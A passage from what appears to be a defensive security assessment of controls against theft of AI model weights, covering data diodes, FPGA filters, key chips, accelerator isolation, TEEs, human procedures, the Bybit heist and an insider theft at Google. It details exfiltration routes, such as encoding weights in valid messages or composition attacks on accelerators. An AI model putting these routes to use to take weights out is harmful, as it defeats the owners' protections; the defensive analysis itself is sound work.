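| FPGA filter with its configuration port disconnected | A file that someone loaded before installation | A visit with the right equipment, or a forgotten second port |
| Separate key-storage chip | Circuits and a little firmware | A firmware update or a flaw in the firmware |
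| Accelerator memory isolation | Circuits, often under the control of firmware | Firmware with the manufacturer's signature, or a flaw in the signature check |
| Trusted execution environment (TEE) | Processor circuits, microcode and firmware | An update to any of these, or a flaw in them |

### Links with no return path

A data diode usually consists of a fibre-optic link with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other. Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, but *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes one built for about $70. It uses two converters, each with a transmit port and a receive port. A fibre runs from the first converter's transmit port to the second's receive port, and no fibre runs back. The first converter works only if it detects incoming light, so a splitter feeds it a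 copy of its own signal.

Electrical tape was enough to cover the second converter's unused transmitter in the experiment, but in a real installation somebody could peel it off and plug in a fibre, so it's better to have no transmitter there. The test computers also had ordinary network cables between them, to automate the experiments. A cable like that would make a diode on a Weight Enclave useless, so the assessor has to trace every cable, including those that only administrators use.

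A diode that carries data into the enclave stops weights from leaving by that link, even if the attacker controls the computers at both ends. One that carries data out stops outsiders from sending commands to malware in the enclave, but the malware can still send out the weights. Sending 2 terabytes of weights at 1 gigabit per second would take 4.4 hours. Story and den Besten note that armed forces and intelligence agencies use diodes mainly to keep secrets in, while safety-critical industries use them to keep interference out. A developer who copies a nuclear plant's arrangement may install the diode in the wrong direction for protecting weights.

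An enclave has to send out some answers, so an inward diode can't close it completely. The diode does let the developer bring in prompts and training data at high speed while everything outbound goes through a separate, slow line. Separate paths also make it much harder for an attacker to use the same path to launch an attack and bring out the results, as GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, points out in its security manual.

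The main practical drawback is that the receiver can't request missing data. Story and den Besten found that 99.99% of their losses happened because the receiving program was too slow, and that one common tool, netcat, completed only 94% of transfers. Better settings and redundant copies made transfers reliable. None of this changes the classification, because software affects only whether the data arrives, not which direction it flows.

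Not all products described as one-way work like this. In *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) propose an AI terminal for places such as hospitals that runs a small model on site and receives data only through a one-way channel. They have applied for a patent on parts of the design. The receiver must never transmit on that channel, and they describe three ways to achieve this.

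| What prevents transmission | Srinivasan and Vasu's rating | Verdict under full software compromise |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite or broadcast receiver has no transmit circuitry | Unconditional | Holds |
| A certified hardware diode sits on the line | Unconditional | Holds |
| The operating system and a firewall block outbound traffic from an ordinary network card | Conditional on correct software | Fails |

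Their formal argument covers all three rows because it assumes the property is true, regardless of what keeps it true. This classification, however, depends on what keeps it true. The property holds in the first two rows because, as they put it, "Software cannot provision hardware that does not exist." In the third row, the transmitter exists, and only software stops it from transmitting.

Even the strongest version covers only one channel. The terminal also displays its results as optical codes, which the user scans with a phone. Malicious software could display the model in these codes instead. At 3 kilobytes per code and ten codes per second, a camera could collect the paper's example model, which is about 1 gigabyte, in about nine hours.

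A one-way link can also carry an attack inwards. Srinivasan and Vasu list several possible attacks, including data that exploits a flaw in the program that decodes it. They propose rejecting anything without a valid signature before processing it, but software performs that check.

### Circuits that run no instructions

CyBOK's *Hardware Security* (2021), a reference text, describes a processor as a series of layers. Transistors form logic gates, gates form modules such as registers and arithmetic units, and modules form a processor that runs instructions. A fixed-function circuit has gates and registers but runs no instructions, so an attacker has no program to replace. The counter in a hardware rate limiter can be a circuit of this kind.

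Some security engineers want to use such circuits much more widely, an approach they call hardsec. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Hardware-Based Security (HardSec)* presents the argument of Henry Harrison, a technology entrepreneur. A general-purpose processor does whatever its software specifies, and malware works by reprogramming it. Security software that runs on the same kind of processor is open to the same attack. Hardsec therefore replaces the processor with logic that can do only one job. CU Times' *hardsec could help dumb devices protect against smart hackers* (2020) describes this logic as less complex and "non-Turing-machine", meaning it can't run arbitrary programs.

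Much of this logic is built as a finite state machine, a circuit that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to its input. Suppose an enclave may send out only temperature readings, each consisting of the letter T, four digits and a line break. A filter enforcing this rule starts in a state that accepts only a T. It then passes through four states that accept only a digit and one that accepts only a line break, and returns to the start. Any other character sends the filter to a seventh state, which blocks the outgoing line until somebody resets the filter by hand.

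An engineer can check every case this filter can face because the circuit retains only its current state from earlier inputs. With seven states and 256 possible values for each byte, there are 1,792 cases, so the exhaustive testing that US nuclear regulators ask for is feasible. The check applies to the design, though, so someone still has to confirm that the chip matches it.

Custom chips are expensive to design and their mistakes can't be fixed, so hardsec products generally use FPGAs. *Minimizing Risk with FPGAs and Hardware-Based Security*, from Owl Cyber Defense, which sells such products, acknowledges that an FPGA's configuration file can be replaced, the same weakness that defeated Cisco's Trust Anchor module. An FPGA filter counts as hardware logic only if the attacker cannot deliver a new file.

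Disconnecting the obvious configuration port may not be enough to stop software from rewriting an FPGA. Many FPGAs reload their layout from a separate memory chip at power-on, so that chip should be write-protected too. Some can also change their own layout through an internal port, which the design must leave unused. Once all these paths are closed, a technician has to visit to fix a bug, which is inconvenient but intended.

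In *Secure Cross-Domain Data Validation with Field Programmable Gate Arrays*, Cliche, Brock and colleagues show how much software can remain around a hardware filter. They linked two virtual machines through an FPGA and transferred data up to seven times as fast as through ordinary network software. One circuit, the Memory Guard, controls which processor core may read or write each section of the FPGA's memory. Engineers set its rules when they build the circuit, so software can't change them afterwards.

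The trace reveals three weak points. First, the Memory Guard identifies a virtual machine by its processor core, but the hypervisor assigns virtual machines to cores. An attacker who controls the hypervisor can run malicious code on a core that has permission, and the unchanged rule will allow the transfer. Second, the filter that inspects the data has a "passthrough" mode, which lets everything through. If software can select that mode, it can turn off the inspection. Third, the FPGA shares a chip with the processor, and on such chips the processor normally loads the FPGA's configuration. A separate FPGA with no passthrough mode and no connection to the hypervisor would avoid all three problems but be somewhat less convenient.

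### Harmful data that fits the rule

A filter that nobody can corrupt may still let the weights out, because an attacker can encode them in messages that the filter correctly accepts as valid. The temperature filter allows 10,000 different messages, so each one can carry about 13 bits of the attacker's data. At 1,000 messages per second, sending the weights would take 38 years, or a little over two years after 16-fold compression. Sending a 256-bit key would take only 20 messages, or a fiftieth of a second.

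Filters for richer formats are much less effective at limiting outbound weights. Cliche and colleagues' filter checks whether data follows the grammar of JSON, a common text format for structured data. JSON can contain text of any length, and standard encodings turn any file into text at the expense of making it a third larger. The filter can check 24 megabits per second, so 2 terabytes of weights could pass as valid JSON in about ten days, or in 15 hours after compression. A format filter is useful against malformed files that exploit flaws in the receiving program, but how well it limits outbound weights depends on how many bits the format allows and how fast the link runs.

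Real documents are too complicated for a small circuit to check, so some products combine software with hardware. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes the company's own appliance, which uses content disarm and reconstruction. This generally means extracting the useful information from a file and building a new file around it. A sound design has software convert the file into a very simple format and a circuit check the result. If an attacker takes over the converter, the circuit still blocks anything outside the simple format, but it can't distinguish a report from a slice of the weights.

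Another approach is to require approval. Isode, a software company, describes an export diode that checks each item for a cryptographic tag showing that an approved process inside the network has examined it. An attacker can't forge the tag without the key, but if the approved process runs on a compromised server, the attacker can use it to approve the weights, and the diode will release them. The trace therefore has to include whatever issues the tag.

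Government advice also warns against relying on one device. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), on moving data between networks with different levels of trust, rejects the idea that a single appliance can eliminate risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) says that securing such transfers involves more than installing a data diode.

### Chips that keep keys

A key is small enough to get through almost any filter or rate cap, so it is safest in a chip that has no command for releasing it. Many servers contain such a chip, called a trusted platform module (TPM). A hardware security module (HSM) is a larger device for the same purpose. The chip generates the key internally and keeps it there. The host sends data to the chip for decryption and gets back the result.

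An attacker who controls the host can't copy the key but can still use it. If an encrypted drive is connected to that host, the attacker can send the chip the same requests as the legitimate software and receive readable weights. The control therefore has to be assessed separately for two attacks. It stops an attacker from taking the key away to decrypt a stolen drive elsewhere, but not from decrypting the drive on the host itself.

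Key-storage chips are slow, so many systems use the chip only to unlock a second key, which the host keeps in ordinary memory and uses to decrypt the drive. An attacker can read the second key from memory and decrypt the drive with it, even though the chip has kept its own key secret.

The SL5 draft's arrangement avoids both problems. Thiergart and colleagues want the key store inside the accelerator, so that the key and the decrypted weights both stay there. They also want each accelerator to leave the factory with its own identity key, for example in fuses that the manufacturer burns into the chip. Software cannot restore a burned fuse. But the manufacturer could keep a copy of the key, and anyone who stole that copy could impersonate the accelerator.

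Most key-storage chips run some firmware, so the assessor should ask whether it accepts updates and who can sign them.

### Accelerators that exclude the host

The SL5 draft treats each accelerator as its own security domain, separate from the server that contains it. Weights arrive encrypted, and before decrypting them the accelerator must block the host's access to the relevant memory, including direct transfers that bypass the host's processor. It must also finish encrypting the results before it restores access. The order matters because a one-millisecond gap would be long enough to copy 50 megabytes over a connection that carries 50 gigabytes per second.

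The host must have no way to override these restrictions, even with full privileges. Several other requirements support them:

| Requirement in the SL5 draft | What it prevents | What the assessor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator controls its own memory isolation | The host reads the weights | Whether circuits or firmware set the boundaries |
| The accelerator accepts only firmware with the manufacturer's signature | The host installs firmware that turns off the isolation | Who holds the signing key, and whether the signature check is sound |
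| The accelerator runs only signed programs | An attacker runs a program that copies out the weights | Whether the signed programs have flaws |
| Accelerators encrypt the data they send each other | Someone reads weights from the connections between chips | Whether the host ever handles the keys |
| Accelerators prove their identity and firmware to each other and to remote systems | A fake or altered accelerator receives the weights | Whether anyone can copy the identity key |

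An accelerator that meets these requirements protects the weights from the host much better than an ordinary one, but it still depends on some software, because programs on the accelerator have to read the weights to use them. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a signed program can work inside the isolated memory, where the isolation offers no protection. Accelerator isolation can therefore withstand a compromised host but fail if the attacker also compromises the accelerator's own programs.

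An attacker may not need a flaw. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which a host combines permitted operations to extract data. Much of a model consists of large tables of weights that the accelerator multiplies by lists of numbers. If the list is 1 followed by zeros, the result is the first column of the table. Moving the 1 to the second place gives the second column, and so on. If the host can choose the inputs and see the result of a single layer, it can read a table with 16,000 columns in 16,000 ordinary multiplication requests.

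The draft mentions two possible defences. The accelerator could check that operations follow an approved sequence. A research design called Ascend-CC does this in firmware, so the check is still software under the strict definition. Alternatively, a developer could combine many operations into one larger program, a fused kernel, and verify that it can't leak the weights. The host would then never see the results of individual layers. Using fused kernels doesn't need the manufacturer's help, but it complicates the developer's work. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether either defence is practical for training and research.

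Physical attack is another gap. According to the draft, the threat models behind commercial accelerators exclude it, whereas SL5 requires tamper protection wherever readable weights exist. The gap remains on NVIDIA's accelerators even with confidential computing switched on, as *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains. Confidential computing controls who may read the accelerator's main memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow, so someone who can attach a probe to that memory may be able to read them. This doesn't change the verdict on software attacks, but it means the protection also depends on the locks and guards around the server.

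Jain and colleagues propose a partial remedy that scatters the weights around memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. They acknowledge that an attacker who controls the host's operating system, hypervisor or firmware can defeat it. The control therefore depends on software, even though it defends against an attack on hardware.

### What a trusted execution environment adds

TEEs come last because they depend on the most changeable parts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how they work. The processor isolates the program's memory and turns off debugging tools that could reveal what is happening inside. It also measures the code as it loads and signs the measurements with a key built into the hardware, which produces an attestation. A separate key server checks the attestation and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the code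 is the expected version.

There are two ways to extend this protection to an accelerator with its own TEE. In the simpler one, only the accelerator has the key. The server passes along encrypted data that it cannot read, so it needs no TEE. In the other, a TEE on the server's processor decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator. The weights are then readable in two places, and a flaw in either TEE can expose them. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on the processor's TEE and fall short of the SL5 draft for a related reason.

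Pattern Labs and Anthropic also report the conditions RAND sets for relying on a TEE at its two highest security levels. The TEE must resist physical attack, generate and store the key to the weights itself, and run only code that has been specified in advance, audited and signed.

Whether a TEE passes depends mainly on what the assessor counts as software. Microcode and firmware implement much of a TEE, so it fails if they count as software. If the assessor trusts the manufacturer's signature checks and excludes microcode and firmware, the TEE can hold against the operating system and the hypervisor. But AMD's microcode check was faulty, and on an affected machine without the fix, the TEE fails under either definition.

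Full software compromise includes the program inside the TEE. Attestation proves that the right program started, but that program may contain a flaw that a malicious prompt can exploit. The TEE will then shield the attacker's activity from the rest of the machine as thoroughly as it shielded the original program. A TEE by itself therefore can't be rated "holds" for the weights it processes. It is still worth having because it greatly reduces the amount of code that has to be correct.

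### A module with no general-purpose software

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) describes a more radical design, the secure weight module, a proposed device that would store a model's weights and do all the computation with them inside a tamper-resistant case. More than 20 experts in industry, government and other organisations contributed to the paper's list of priorities, which ranks the module eighth in importance. Confidential computing, which protects data in TEEs while a system uses it, ranks fourth.

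The module would have no operating system, hypervisor, drivers or general-purpose instruction set. Its memory would be split into a write-once store for the weights and a working area for inputs and outputs. Fixed pathways between them would allow the calculations but not let the weights reach the working area. A separate circuit would check for invalid operations.

On an ordinary accelerator, an attacker who has taken over the server looks for a program that can read the weights and makes it copy them out. Removing the general-purpose software would leave the module with no such program, so the attacker could only send prompts and receive answers, as an ordinary user does. Gekker and colleagues also expect the simpler design to be easier to verify mathematically than a commercial processor with billions of transistors.

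The module would be hard to build. Existing HSMs contain fairly simple encryption circuits, while this module would need the power of a full AI accelerator, and the paper suggests that security should reduce its performance by less than a tenth. FIPS 140-3, the current US standard for tamper-resistant encryption devices, wasn't explicitly designed to withstand attacks by nation-states. Leading firms estimate that suitable tamper resistance would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production.

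Gekker and colleagues want hardware to enforce the module's central guarantees whatever happens to the software, but they also want secure patches and firmware updates. These goals are in tension because this report counts anything an update can change as software. The module would therefore be rated "holds" only if updates could not affect the pathways around the weights, and a mistake in those pathways could then be fixed only by replacing the hardware.

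Even a perfect module would reveal something about the model through its answers. In distillation, an attacker sends a model many prompts and trains another model to imitate the replies. The module could make this harder by returning only the most likely tokens, hiding the model's reasoning or adding random noise. Gekker and colleagues consider the problem unsolved. AI models have nothing comparable to the decades of cryptographic research that support claims about what an HSM's outputs reveal.

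The design covers only inference, which means running a finished model. A laboratory also has to train its models, adjust them and study their internal workings, all of which require the kind of access to the weights that the module is meant to prevent. The copies used for this work would remain on ordinary accelerators, and a thief would go after those instead.

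## Procedures carried out by people

Even a laboratory with excellent hardware needs people to repair accelerators, carry drives between buildings and decide who may enter. An attacker can't reprogram a person, but many human procedures still can't serve as a fallback when all the software is compromised, because the person acts on what a computer shows. The operators of Marszal's hydrogen reactor had this problem when the attacker froze their display.

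The assessor therefore needs to find out what the person relies on.

| Procedure | What the person relies on | What an attacker can do through software | Verdict under full software compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people count the drives in a safe | Their eyes and a handwritten list | Nothing | Holds |
| A technician checks that a port has no cable in it | Their eyes | Nothing | Holds |
| An escort stays beside a visitor | Their eyes | Nothing | Holds |
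| A manager approves a transfer | A screen | Describe a different transfer | Fails |
| A guard answers an alarm | Sensors and the program that reads them | Keep the alarm silent | Fails |
| A receptionist admits anyone with a valid badge | The badge database | Add a badge | Fails |

Some procedures carried out by people depend on software even though they appear not to. If a compromised server prints a packing list, the attacker can choose what it says. A phone call to confirm an order also depends on software, and AI can now imitate a colleague's voice.

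"Holds" covers only what the person can observe. An escort can see a technician plug in a laptop but not what the laptop sends, and someone who counts drives can't tell what is on them. The 125-gigabyte compressed copy of the weights fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so a guard who searches bags could easily miss it, though the guard would probably find a stolen server.

### Three approvals and one false screen

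On 21 February 2025, attackers took more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record. The money was in a "cold wallet", a store meant to be safe from online attack. At least three people had to sign digitally to move it, and three people did.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how the attackers got those signatures. Bybit's staff used Safe{Wallet}, another company's web application, to propose transfers and collect approvals. The attackers first compromised a Safe developer's laptop. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), they also hijacked session tokens, which keep a user logged in, to get around multi-factor authentication. They then altered a code file that Safe's web page loaded into users' browsers.

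The altered code worked in four steps:

1. It checked whether the user was one of Bybit's signers. Everyone else got the normal application.
2. When a Bybit signer went to approve a transfer, it saved a copy of the genuine transaction and substituted the attackers' own.
3. It sent the substitute to the signer's wallet, which signed it.
4. It put the genuine transaction back in the record, with the new signature attached, for the next signer to see.

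The substitute transaction, which looked like a transfer of zero tokens, changed the address where the cold wallet's program found its instructions. The wallet then ran the attackers' code, and the attackers emptied it. Sikder (2025) reported in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* that the malicious file disappeared from Safe's site two minutes after the attack.

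Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou said that the web address was genuine and the details on the page looked correct. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the page and didn't check carefully what their wallets were asking them to sign. The criticism is fair, but a careful check would have been hard. Some wallet devices can't display such a transaction readably. Others list its fields, most of them long strings of characters, and the most important difference was a 1 in place of a 0. Bybit had approved a genuine transaction with a 1 in that field a few weeks earlier.

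Secure key storage didn't help, because the attackers only needed the owners to use their keys and had no need to copy them. More signers wouldn't have helped much either, because all three people who gave approval depended on the same web page, which made a single altered file a common-cause failure.

The case also shows why the assumed scope of a compromise matters. DL News reported that the security firm Sygnia investigated and found no compromise of Bybit's own infrastructure. An assessor who assumed that the attacker controlled everything inside Bybit, but nothing at its suppliers, would have approved the control that failed.

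Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet program that allows only ordinary transfers, which a signing device could display in plain words. This is good advice for weight transfers too, but it moves the trust from a web page to a small device with its own firmware, so a strict assessor would still count the control as dependent on software.

### Two clicks, two keys or a divided secret

Dual authorisation requires two people to approve an action. Thiergart and colleagues want it especially for operations on protected models and their encryption keys, and they require at least one of the two people to be a custodian from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. They accept either "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows" as enforcement, but these are very different controls under full software compromise.

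Suppose an approval page shows two managers a request for a server to copy encrypted weights to drive 0417 for the company's second site. An attacker who controls the page can display that request while the managers' devices sign a different one, such as a request to release the key for a drive the attacker already has.

| Arrangement | What the two people do | What the attacker can still do through software | Verdict under full software compromise |
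|---|---|---|---|
| Approval workflow | Each reads a screen and approves | Misdescribe the request or invent the approvals | Fails |
| Safe with two mechanical locks | Each turns a key, and both check which drive comes out | Put the wrong data on a drive before it goes into the safe | Holds for the removal of drives |
| Decryption key in two parts, kept offline | Each brings one part to the receiving site | Copy the key once a compromised machine combines the parts | Holds while the parts are separate |

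Physical keys held by two people work best when they guard an object, because both people can see what they are releasing. A key switch that a computer reads is much weaker, since the attacker can make the computer behave as if both keys had turned. It would be better to wire two key switches in series into the power supply of the only machine that writes drives. The machine then can't run until both people turn their keys, though its software still controls what it writes.

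Cutting a 256-bit key into four equal pieces is a poor way to split it, because a thief with three of them has only 2^64 possibilities left to try, which a state could manage. A better method gives one person a random 256-bit number, A, and a second person B = K ⊕ A. Here K is the key, and ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Combining the parts gives back the key, since A ⊕ B = K, but either part alone is random bits and leaves all 2^256 possibilities open.

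If one holder falls ill, however, the key is lost. A scheme with three holders, any two of whom are enough, avoids this by hiding the key in a straight line. If the secret is 7, the line could be y = 7 + 3x, and the holders get its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two points determine the line and so the 7, but many lines pass through one point. (Real systems do the sum with remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single point reveals nothing at all.)

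A split key is vulnerable when its parts are combined, because the machine that combines them has the whole key and can keep a copy if it is compromised. The machine that encrypted the drive also had the whole key. The parts should therefore be combined only inside hardware that the host can't read, and each drive should have its own key so that a leaked key exposes only one drive.

### Pairs, escorts and couriers

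Unlike dual authorisation, which concerns approval, two-person integrity concerns who is present. Thiergart and colleagues apply two-person integrity to the shielded Red Zones, where two authorised people must be present at all times. Only staff at SenL-5, the highest of five sensitivity levels, may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians and staff one level below, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout the visit, and somebody must log everything they do.

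The two-person rule needs no software, but enforcing it may. The draft includes a vestibule with two interlocking doors at every entrance, along with multi-factor authentication and sensors that detect a second person slipping through. In most products a computer runs all of this, so an attacker who compromises it could let someone in alone. The two people inside would still be a safeguard, provided that they challenge anyone they don't recognise and neither of them leaves, even briefly.

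Alarms have a similar weakness. The rules the draft adopts give guards 5 minutes to respond where sensitive material lies in the open and 15 minutes where it is locked away. The time limit starts when the alarm sounds, and an attacker who controls the alarm software can stop it from sounding.

For transfers too large for the outbound rate cap, the draft calls for encrypted media "with appropriate physical safeguards" and leaves the details to each developer. A procedure that doesn't depend on software could work as follows:

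- Two custodians take the drive from the safe, put it in a bag with a numbered tamper-evident seal, and write both serial numbers in a bound book.
- Two couriers carry it. Everyone who hands it over or receives it checks the seal and signs by hand.
- The people with the parts of the decryption key travel separately, and only after the drive has arrived. A thief who ambushes the couriers gets no key.
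- Every month, someone who handles no drives compares the books from both sites. The drives issued should equal those received, destroyed or still in the safe.

An attacker could forge a message that the drive has arrived. The key holders would then travel to the receiving site, find no drive, and discover the theft. The procedure doesn't limit how many copies leave on each drive, so a 20-terabyte drive could carry ten copies of a 2-terabyte model.

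### How far a company can vet its staff

Both rules assume that the two people aren't working for the same thief. Thiergart and colleagues base the depth of their background checks on what a person can access. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and people at the two highest levels are also interviewed, as are their referees.

Other obligations increase with the level. SenL-3 staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, SenL-4 staff must give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff must accept restrictions that continue after they leave. The company screens staff again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and also after a warning sign.

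The draft describes this as the strongest approximation of a government clearance that a private company can feasibly achieve, and its first open question is whether that is enough. A company can use only the records that the law lets it see. The draft suggests that developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that defending research ideas against highly capable states could require intensive vetting, and that some measures might need government support and years of preparation.

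The doubt is justified, because the SL5 attacker has years to recruit someone and can wait until after the checks. Vetting also examines a person's past, and a custodian with a clean record may still give in if someone threatens their family.

Requiring two people for an operation helps if vetting misses a few corrupt custodians. Suppose a state has recruited 2 of a site's 50 custodians. A custodian chosen at random has a 4% chance of being a recruit, but a random pair has only a 1 in 1,225 chance of being both recruits. If a new pair is drawn every day for two years, the chance that the recruits share at least one shift rises to about 45%. They can arrange a shared shift sooner if they can swap shifts, and an attacker who controls the program that makes the roster can arrange one for them, so it is safer to draw the pairs by lot in front of witnesses. The developer could also require three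 people for the most dangerous operations.

### How much a second person adds against mistakes

People also make honest mistakes, and there are formulas for these. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the nuclear industry, which describes a method called THERP, covers cases where people's errors aren't independent. For example, a second checker who watches or trusts the first is likely to miss the same thing.

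Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five formulas are all versions of one:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a)k

Here k is how often the second person would fail if working independently, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The handbook sets a at 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. If each person alone misses 1% of wrongly labelled drives, the results are as follows:

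| Dependence | Second person misses a drive that the first missed | Both miss a given drive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | 50% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 100% | 1 in 100 |

A second person makes the check a hundred times better if the two work independently, but only twice as good if the second depends heavily on the first. A third person who depends just as heavily on the second would reduce the chance of failure only to about 1 in 390. Separating the two checkers is usually more worthwhile than adding another. Analysts choose the level of dependence partly by how closely the tasks are related in function, place and time. Two guards who look into the same bag together are highly dependent. The dependence is much lower if the second guard works at an outer gate, counts again and writes down the result before seeing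 the first guard's figure.

The exact percentages deserve little trust. Yang and Park point out that the handbook did not document a basis for its values of a and recommended revising them when data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over forty years. In a preliminary test, Yang and Park estimated a from the errors of student operators on a simulated nuclear plant. The estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, and most were far above the handbook's low and moderate levels. Each estimate comes from at most 16 trials, and the same person performed both actions in each pair, so the results don't show how well one person checks another.

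These figures apply to mistakes but not to bribery or coercion, because a bribed guard deliberately lets through the drive that holds the stolen weights instead of missing 1% of drives at random. The guard can also distract an honest partner or choose a shift when the partner is tired. An assessor can use the formulas to compare ways of arranging a check but shouldn't present the result as the chance that a thief will get through.

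### An engineer who was allowed to read the files

The thefts from Google by Linwei Ding, a software engineer, show that an insider can get past many procedures. Ding took documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputing software, not model weights. The government counted 1,255 documents, with about 14,000 pages, copied between spring 2022 and spring 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

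In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge, Vince Chhabria, let the theft convictions stand, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and the company he was forming in China (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). But in August he acquitted Ding of espionage because there was too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government. Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026) and is appealing.

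According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Google had guards, cameras, badge readers, two-factor logins and a system that monitored certain data transfers. It also restricted the files to staff who needed them, but Ding was one of those staff. Ding allegedly copied text from the files into the notes application on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, a method that helped Ding avoid immediate detection.

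Other safeguards relied on people telling the truth. While Ding was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days, so the records showed Ding at work. On 8 December, after Google noticed a more recent upload, Ding signed a statement that all copies were gone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* summarises trial evidence that Ding downloaded the stolen files to a personal computer less than two weeks before resigning. The indictment dates the resignation email to 26 December, so the download came after the signed statement.

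Better vetting at hiring would probably not have stopped this, since Ding had worked at Google for three years before the first upload. The SL5 draft's rules on second jobs and foreign contacts would have depended on Ding reporting them, and Ding told Google about neither of the two Chinese companies. An outbound rate cap wouldn't have stopped it either. At 3 kilobytes a page, 14,000 pages of text come to 42 megabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second line can carry in six minutes.

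The procedure needed to stop the theft was dual authorisation for anything leaving the network, with a second person opening each file before it went out. Ding sent fewer than four files a day on average, so reading them was feasible. Reading every file sent by every employee of a large company with ordinary internet access is not feasible, which is a good argument for keeping such material on an isolated network where exports are rare. A reviewer who reads files on a screen depends on software, so this control would fail under full software compromise. It could still have caught Ding, who did not need to hack anything.

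Google's logs contained evidence of Ding's earlier uploads, but its investigators didn't find it until late December 2023, about 19 months after the first upload, once they learned that he had appeared at an investor conference as the head of a Chinese start-up. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". An insider with a state's help would be harder to catch than Ding was.

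### Haste, routine and exceptions

A procedure degrades when people stop following it, much as a shield degrades when its door seal wears out. Bybit's signers were approving what looked like a routine transfer, and Ding's colleague was apparently doing a favour. In both cases, the protection disappeared without requiring a change to the written procedure.

| How the procedure decays | What the records show | A drill that reveals it |
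|---|---|---|
| Haste: the second person signs without looking | Two approvals a few seconds apart | Offer a drive whose serial number doesn't match the paperwork |
| Routine: nobody expects to find anything | Hundreds of checks and no refusals | Hide a marked memory card in a bag that is due for a search |
| Exceptions: staff skip a step for a manager or an urgent job | The same reason for an exception, week after week | Have a senior person ask to enter alone |
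| Tidying up: staff fill in the log afterwards | Identical times, or a whole week in the same handwriting | Visit in the middle of a shift and compare the log with the room |

Records are useful only if the attacker can't edit them. A compromised server can fake a plausible delay between two approvals or delete the record of an exception, so the important logs should be on paper, in bound books with numbered pages. Someone who doesn't write the logs should review them.

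The SL5 draft requires tests of whether data can get out but lets each organisation decide how often to run them. A few successful drills prove little. If guards miss 10% of hidden cards, they have a 4% chance of finding 30 in a row, so 30 straight successes suggest only that the miss rate is probably below about 10%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 drills without a miss. Drills must also be a surprise, because guards who know that a test is due will search more carefully.

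Some exceptions are unavoidable, such as letting a fire crew in without an escort. Each one should have a written reason, a named approver and an end date. If a site makes the same exception most weeks, the assessor should judge the exception, because that is the procedure staff actually follow.

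## Whether formally verified software can count as reliable

A strict assessor treats all software as unreliable, even a 10,000-line program with a mathematical proof of correctness. A more lenient assessor makes an exception for small programs whose developers have proved them correct. The choice used to matter little because such programs were rare, but AI has recently made the proofs much easier to produce.

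### What the seL4 proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program may do. A proof covers all inputs, whereas testing tries only some. If the proof is machine-checked, a small program called a proof checker checks every step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel does little more than keep programs apart and pass messages between them, leaving jobs such as file storage to ordinary programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that they designed the kernel to make the proof manageable. Most existing software was not designed this way, which makes it harder to verify.

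The proof links three descriptions of the kernel:

behaviours of the machine code ⊆ behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on its left is also included on its right, so if the specification never lets one program alter another's data without permission, the machine code never does either. Confidentiality needs an extra argument because it involves comparing what a program sees in different runs. Because the proof covers the machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler, which translates C into processor instructions.

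The full set of proofs does not cover every processor. The company Proofcraft (2026) finished the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm chips only in August 2026, with support from the NCSC, and had just begun to prove that the system sets itself up correctly on those chips.

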